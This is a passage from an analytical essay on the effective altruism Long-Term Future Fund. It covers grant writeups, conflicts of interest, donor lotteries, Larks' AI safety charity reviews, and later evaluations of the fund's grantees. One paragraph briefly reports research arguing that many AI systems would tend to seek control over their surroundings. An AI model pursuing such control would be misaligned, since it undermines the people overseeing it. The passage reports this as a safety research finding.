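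Habryka answered that managers should fund whatever they think most effective, even when their evidence is hard to communicate, and then work hard to communicate what they can. He thought his writeup would make sense to people who knew this kind of work, though it might not convince a completely independent observer. The organisers had read the book and wanted to give it as a prize. Yagudin added that this was probably why they would accept any book, that he had promised them nothing, and that $43 was an upper limit. Another commenter did not want anyone to persuade olympiad students to join a movement, and preferred a book about how to think, which Habryka agreed should come first.

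He guessed that a good first impression on a top contestant was easily worth $50, and that a full set of the book would make a much better impression than a booklet. He had lent his printed copy to at least five people, and thought perhaps one of them would have read the book if given only a link or the first few chapters.

The replies answered the practical objections well but were weaker on evidence. Habryka's main evidence came from people who had read the book and then joined. Hundreds of thousands of people had read it, and most did not go on to work on the long-term future. The case for the grant therefore depended on how many olympiad students would do so *because* of the gift, and nobody in the discussion had a figure. But the project cost less than one of Zhu's grants, and it would probably have been worth the money if it led even one or two very able students into AI safety who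 would not otherwise have gone. That makes it a reasonable gamble, but hard to defend to a donor who expects something closer to GiveWell's standard. A private donor paid for the books while CEA was still deciding, so the fund spent nothing on them.

### Conflicts of interest

The writeups also showed how close some managers were to the people they funded. Habryka recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman to do research with John Salvatier on how experts can pass on their skills. He wrote that he hesitated because he and Flexman lived in the same group house, because he was the main person behind the recommendation, and because he had seen no evidence of Flexman's competence that an outsider could verify. He went ahead because Salvatier had strongly recommended Flexman and because he thought the grant was very unlikely to do harm.

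CFAR provided administrative support to LessWrong, which made Habryka technically its employee. He added this disclosure to the forum post after publishing it. He felt no pressure to avoid criticising CFAR as an organisation, but admitted he was slightly more reluctant to criticise individuals who worked in the same building. Zhu mentioned that he and Srinivasan had founded a software company together, but as part of Srinivasan's record rather than as a possible conflict of interest.

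Readers' main objection to the friendships was that they suggested applicants without connections had a worse chance. Habryka had said that he sometimes turned down a good plan because he had no time to assess an applicant he did not know. One commenter found this understandable but very unfortunate, and wanted a fund where knowing a grantmaker was not a key part of getting a grant. Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of his grantees, although references from people he trusted mattered a good deal. He estimated that vetting a stranger properly would take at least five extra hours and often ten. That would add 250 to 500 hours to the whole round, which he thought volunteers with other jobs could not manage.

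By August the managers were labelling possible conflicts of interest, including in three of Zhu's four writeups. Stag Lynn had been living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him, so Habryka added a second opinion. The head of Roam Research, a note-taking company that received $10,000, was Zhu's friend and former housemate. Alexander Siegenfeld, who received $20,000 to study complex systems, had been Zhu's friend since university.

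When a reader asked how the committee handled such cases, Habryka described an informal procedure. A manager with a possible conflict explained it in the committee's voting spreadsheet, and the others decided whether the manager should withdraw from the vote. So far they had always agreed with the manager's own view. Any manager could also veto a grant. Habryka expected a more formal policy by the next round. Another reader thought the explanation belonged in the main report. That seems right, because donors can learn from a label that a conflict exists, but not whether the manager concerned voted.

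### Benefits and costs of the long writeups

Applicants benefited mainly from learning what a funder really thought. Habryka also invited rejected applicants to ask for feedback in public. In assessing the EA Hotel in Blackpool, which gave free or cheap lodging to people working on effective altruist projects, he criticised its founder for seeking press attention. This let the founder reply that reporters had turned up against the hotel's wishes and that it had since refused about 20 media requests. Habryka published the exchange with the founder's permission and marked his own criticism as mostly false.

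Donors could also hold managers to what they had written. In April Habryka had said he wanted to talk much more with the organisers of AI Safety Camp before renewing its grant. In August he recommended another $41,000 and admitted he had not found time to do so. He had also discovered, after approving the grant, that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event. This reflects poorly on the decision, but donors would not have learned of it from a report in Wage's style.

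Explaining the grants in public exposed some grantees to ridicule. The April post drew more than 180 comments, and one anonymous commenter mocked several recipients. The commenter dismissed Robert Miles's videos as unsuccessful, although those he made for the popular channel Computerphile often had more than 100,000 views. The commenter also ridiculed personal details that the fund had published from Lauren Lee's application.

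Habryka's own candour could be uncomfortable too. In August he wrote that he had learned little from Lynette Bye's 60 or so testimonials from coaching clients, because none contained anything negative. When he discussed Jess Whittlestone, who received the largest grant of that round, $75,080, he also attacked at length an article co-written by the head of the centre where she worked. Both women received their grants, but anyone searching for their names could now find a funder's reservations about them or their workplace.

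For three grants, those August writeups also gave donors a detailed account of one manager's doubts instead of the reasons that had persuaded the others. Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report that other managers had been keener than he was on the grants to Bye, Whittlestone and Chris Chambers, a professor who promoted a reform of scientific publishing. He might not have made them on his own, but he explained them because he had more time to write.

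One commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's April post found it more transparent and informative than a typical GiveWell report. They feared that making Habryka defend every writeup against petty, uncharitable and sometimes rude comments would discourage anyone from writing such a report again. They asked critics to skip unimportant questions and phrase the rest kindly. Another commenter worried that harsh attacks would make it harder to find fund managers. A third disagreed, arguing that people who direct so much of the movement's money need to hear all the criticism, even criticism made in bad faith.

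Habryka did not want to silence rough first reactions, but he preferred people to describe what they had noticed and how they felt about it before judging. He was "quite happy with the reception" overall. Lack of time was probably the more serious problem. He was a volunteer and did not think that paying him would change much. But a commenter suggested spending about 5% of the fund on administrative staff, which would at least have taken some work off the managers. When someone asked whether he could keep up this level of detail in every round, he put off a full answer because he was too busy.

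### Reporting after 2019

The practice depended heavily on Habryka, and it shrank in 2020, when he had less time for the fund and wrote shorter explanations. The managers still gave substantive reasons and stated their doubts. In 2021, for example, Adam Gleave explained why he was usually wary of paying for doctorates. But nobody took over from Habryka in writing at length about most of the grants in a round.

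Reports also came later. The fund did not post its April 2020 report on the forum until 18 September, two weeks after paying out the next round. By then readers' objections could not affect either set of grants. The last report of 2021 covered payments from July to December, so donors waited months for an explanation of the earliest ones.

Publicity was a condition of taking the fund's money in 2019. Habryka would not identify rejected applicants without their permission, but successful applicants had no such choice. One person the committee recommended that August took money from another source and asked the fund not to publish their name. The managers agreed, but said they would have published it if the fund had made the grant. The rule let donors see where all their money went. But it also gave applicants who feared a public discussion of their abilities a reason to look for money elsewhere,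 and franker writeups made that reason stronger.

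## Deciding whether to give through the fund and judging its results

Someone who wanted to support work on the long-term future could pick the recipients directly, enter a donor lottery, or give to the fund and let its managers choose. Picking well takes a lot of research, which is hard to justify for a gift of a few thousand dollars. Giving to the fund avoids this research, but the donor then needs some reason to think the managers choose well.

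### Donor lotteries

In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a random draw decides who directs all the money. Each person's chance of winning equals their share of the pool. When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) proposed EA Funds in February 2017, it cited a lottery organised by Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a sign that donors wanted to give well with less work. CEA was also discussing with them whether to host the lottery on the new platform.

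Suppose a donor puts $5,000 into a $100,000 lottery pool. The donor has a 5% chance of directing $100,000 and a 95% chance of directing nothing, which averages $5,000, the same as giving alone. But if 20 people each give $5,000 alone and each spend 20 hours choosing a charity, they use 400 hours between them and none of them looks very deeply. In a lottery, only the winner needs to do the research. The winner could spend 100 hours on it, a reasonable amount for $100,000, and each entrant's expected research time would still be only five hours.

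Entrants don't have to share each other's values. A donor who cares about AI loses nothing on average if the other 19 care about malaria, because their own chance of winning is still 5%. This assumes that the last dollar of the $100,000 can do about as much good as the first, which seems safe for a pool of this size because the winner can split it among several recipients.

A lottery therefore suits people who trust their own judgement but lack the time to use it on a small gift. It doesn't give the winner a fund manager's contacts or a stream of applications, which matter most for grants to little-known individuals. A winner who finds nothing better can still give the whole pool to the fund.

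### Hoffman's critique

CEA imagined that anyone in the community might eventually run a fund, and that the managers who made the best grants would attract more money. That would work only if donors could tell which grants were best. Ben Hoffman argued in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (2017) that the movement was asking people to delegate based more on trust than on results.

Hoffman's essay opens with a three-year-old who could earn stickers for eating vegetables and going to sleep on time. One morning she covered her whole sticker chart herself, and seemed to think her parent would be proud. Hoffman thought effective altruism had reached the same stage, and went on to discuss confidence games. On this view, donations and endorsements, like the stickers, are signs of success only if good results came first.

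A funder can make this mistake without being dishonest. It may move from well-tested charities to speculative projects because it expects the projects to do more good, and then treat the higher expectation as progress. One participant in the wider debate pointed out that the funder might just have become more credulous.

In a forum exchange, Hoffman asked CEA to make a principled case for delegating to Beckstead. CEA replied that it had tried to, and pointed to Beckstead's published record and writings. Hoffman accepted that CEA had been clear about the two funds Beckstead managed. He was also interested in the far future and thought the first grant was promising. But he still worried that newcomers drawn in by the movement's public material, much of which was about experiments and audits, would not expect a fund that depended on one person's judgement. He suggested making the case for the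 far future directly instead of attaching it to a message about global poverty.

CEA's evidence didn't really answer Hoffman, because it listed Beckstead's past grants without their results. The committee's long writeups didn't provide results either, since the managers usually wrote them before anyone could know how a grant had turned out.

### How Larks compared charities

Larks, who had raised the funging objection, provided the most persistent outside check. Larks had a background in institutional investment and published a review of AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021, aiming to do for this field roughly what GiveWell does for global health charities or a securities analyst does for companies.

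In each review, Larks summarised papers that an organisation had produced that year and weighed them against its budget. Larks did this by judgement, without a formula, and admitted in 2018 to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". Larks also measured how urgently an organisation needed money by dividing its cash and pledged funding by its planned budget for the next year. In the 2019 review, CHAI had $4.65 million and planned to spend $2.15 million, so it had enough for about 2.2 years. A year later, AI Safety Camp had $28,851 and planned to spend $53,000, so it had enough for about half a year. Larks gave less weight to appeals from charities that already had a year's reserves and wanted much more than 18 months' worth.

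The method relied mainly on public information. Larks thought this made it less biased, because inside information tends to favour a reviewer's friends. Readers could also check most of the information. The method could show that an organisation was producing little for its money, or that a donation could wait. But it measured average output, and a donor needs to know what additional money would achieve. A group that produces ten good papers on $1 million may add another $100,000 to its reserves. The ratio of reserves to budget helps but isn't enough to judge this, since a charity with little cash may also have no good plans for more.

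The reviews also focused more on papers than on outreach, because it is hard to know who deserves credit for growing interest in a subject. Larks acknowledged that new organisations had little output to assess, and thought that the newer an organisation was, the more of its money should come from people who knew it well. This is a good argument for a fund like the Long-Term Future Fund, although Larks also worried that funders who bet on individuals give too much to persuasive speakers and people they know socially.

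Results were hardest to judge when an organisation kept its research secret. MIRI announced in late 2018 that it would keep most of its results private by default. Larks had donated to it for many years but stopped, because a donor could not tell valuable secret research from a failure to produce anything. The fund continued giving to MIRI. A researcher with MIRI funding replied that donors could judge an organisation by what it did publish, even if that was only part of its work. This is true, but it doesn't help much when an organisation publishes almost nothing, as Larks said MIRI did in 2018.

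Other researchers valued the reviews highly. Habryka called one of them "an amazing resource for almost anyone who is working on AI Alignment". Another admirer doubted that anyone could quickly tell which papers had deepened the field's understanding, and thought it was very hard even several years later. The reviews also missed some work because there was so much to cover. Larks' reviews of 2020 and 2021 did not mention Vanessa Kosoy's work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in a world too complex to model fully. MIRI had picked it out as some of its most interesting public work of 2020, and Kosoy had received one of the fund's largest grants.

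### Larks' changing view of the fund

Larks wrote the final donation decisions in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. The decoded decisions show that Larks, initially a sceptic, became one of the fund's donors.

| Review | Where Larks planned to donate |
|---|---|
| 2018 | CHAI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and individual researchers |
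| 2019 | CHAI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Ought, and the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2020 | CHAI, the Long-Term Future Fund, and probably BERI |
| 2021 | The Long-Term Future Fund |

In 2018 Larks doubted that a new committee would solve the underlying problem. Larks reasoned that Beckstead must have come across many possible grants, and would have made them if the fund could really support things that Open Philanthropy couldn't. More managers might at least find additional uncontroversial projects. In the conclusion, which was written in code, Larks preferred to evaluate recipients directly instead of outsourcing the decision. Larks also planned to pay individual researchers after they had done useful work, with no application process. This would remove the need to predict who will succeed, but researchers without savings would still need money to live on while they did the work.

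A year later the committee had changed Larks' mind. In the 2019 review, Larks praised Habryka's openness and judged most of the grants at least plausibly valuable. In the decoded conclusion, Larks explained that the fund gave small donors access to projects they could not otherwise support, at a time when many of the best large organisations had plenty of money. Larks also wanted more grants for doctoral students, which the fund later made.

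Larks mainly criticised the fund for giving over a quarter of the money to major organisations. Donors could evaluate those themselves, so Larks saw these grants as a mild "tax" on people who gave to the fund to reach smaller projects. Larks also disliked that the managers recommended Lauren Lee's project a second time after harsh criticism on the forum, and worried that some grants might provide comfortable positions for people already in the community. The fund replied that it made the second recommendation because of practical problems with the first, not as an extra endorsement.

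In 2020 the share going to large organisations rose to over a third by Larks' count, although the managers had said they wanted to concentrate on small projects and individuals. Larks still thought none of the year's grants "totally egregious", but had a new concern about an anonymous grant to a doctoral student, worth about 3% of the year's total. Larks was fairly confident that the grant was sound, because the fund had described its purpose and used an extra outside reviewer, but thought that anonymity made it harder for donors to oversee the managers.

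The 2021 review was both the most favourable and the most critical. Larks would have made grants accounting for 85% of the fund's money that year, compared with 75% for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Larks also asked organisations which other group they would most like to see funded, and the Long-Term Future Fund was the most common answer by a wide margin. Some organisations may have hoped for grants from it, and the question favoured well-known groups, but Larks thought most of the answers were honest.

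Public reporting, however, had worsened. On 20 December 2021 the fund's website listed no round after April, and its total for payouts "to date" omitted about 55 grants and $3.5 million. The website also did not mention the temporary managers. Larks had been willing to excuse such lapses in a small group of volunteers, but managers could now receive pay through a grant from Open Philanthropy. The fund had also adopted a policy of letting people apply anonymously.

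Larks donated to the fund anyway. In an encoded conclusion, Larks wrote that the information the managers had shared privately was adequate and that their support for individual safety researchers was extremely valuable. Larks wanted the fund to have enough money for skilled people to confidently build careers on its grants.

This decision is hard for an ordinary donor to follow, because Larks had seen drafts of the unpublished reports and a list of applications that had narrowly failed. Larks had also refused to fund other organisations that disclosed too little. Larks warned readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation in the review, having acquired many conflicts that could not all be disclosed, and asked them not to treat the donation as a recommendation. By 2021, even the fund's most careful outside reviewer was relying partly on private access, and readers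 had to trust Larks much as Hoffman had said they were being asked to trust Beckstead.

There was no review in 2022. Larks later explained that the work had become huge and somewhat painful, and that it was never clear how many people it helped. The posts got many upvotes, but so did posts that took much less effort. Some donors said the reviews had influenced them, though sometimes only years later and usually without giving amounts. Another commenter suggested that nobody had taken over because a few large funders supplied most of the money, the people best able to evaluate organisations preferred to make grants or do the work themselves, and many people in the field were on friendly terms.

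### What became of the grants

Larks' figure of 85% measures agreement with the managers' decisions, not what the grantees went on to do. Larks had come closer to measuring results for Open Philanthropy's fellowships for doctoral students in AI, by scanning the publications of the first two classes. Over half of the fellows had published nothing relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021, and only two had written or co-written a paper that Larks considered highly relevant. The programme was not meant only for safety research, so these results don't simply mean it failed, but a donor would want this kind of check.

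Nuño Sempere attempted a similar check on the fund in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He searched for public information about past grantees and assessed each project largely by himself. He did not contact the people involved, because that would have taken much more work and he partly wanted to learn how far an evaluator could get without it. The fund seemed a good test case because its grantees had passed a fairly high bar and formed a clearly defined group. Ozzie Gooen, who had been one of the fund's guest managers that spring, suggested the project, so it was not entirely independent of the fund.

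Larks called the evaluation excellent and read its results as generally quite positive for the fund. That is encouraging, but an evaluation based on public information favours grantees who publish online. It may miss someone who used a grant to study and then took a useful job, and it can't show what a grantee would have done without the money.

Sempere chose not to publish his fuller evaluations, though he recognised that doing so could help the community understand the fund. He thought most grantees had taken reasonable risks, even where they had failed, and that a bad public review could hurt them, especially if his speculative judgement was wrong. As a result, donors could read a thousand words of a manager's doubts about a grantee before the work began, but much less about whether those doubts were justified.

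The later work of a few grantees gives some idea of what the fund helped support. Alex Turner, whom it had paid to take time off teaching, published a paper with colleagues in 2019 on preventing AI systems from doing irreversible damage. Their method made a system consider how its actions would affect its ability to pursue many randomly generated goals. Larks thought the paper was excellent, though hard to understand in places. In 2021 Turner argued that many kinds of AI system would tend to seek control over their surroundings, including some that aim only for a good enough result. Turner had begun this line of research before the grant, so the fund deserves credit for at most some of the time he spent on it.

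John Wentworth published a practical guide in 2021 to doing alignment research outside an organisation. Larks took it as evidence that the fund had been crucial in making such work a viable occupation, and counted this heavily in the fund's favour. If so, the fund also helps people it hasn't paid, who can plan their careers around the possibility of a grant. But Wentworth was one of the fund's successes, and people who tried the same path and gave up are less likely to write guides to it.

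By late 2021, Ought had moved from experiments with human participants to Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. Elicit splits a large task, such as answering a scientific question from the literature, into smaller steps. One of Ought's founders argued that this could be a safer way to train powerful AI than rewarding a system only for its final answers. The fund probably had little to do with the change. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the managers wrote that Ought needed staff more than money, and that they also wanted to reduce its dependence on two funders.

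AI Safety Camp told Larks that it had spent $23,085 in 2019 and $11,162 in 2020, about $34,000 in total, which is less than the single grant of $41,000 it received from the fund in August 2019. The camp may have left money unspent because of the pandemic, or its figures may have excluded some of its events. A short follow-up report on each grant would have explained the difference, and would have given donors more information about the fund's results than another long explanation of why the fund had made the grant.

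### The fund's closure

EA Funds has closed the Long-Term Future Fund to donations and applications. The name of its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, fits the old fund's grantmaking, since Larks estimated that about two thirds of its spending in 2020 and 2021 was related to AI.
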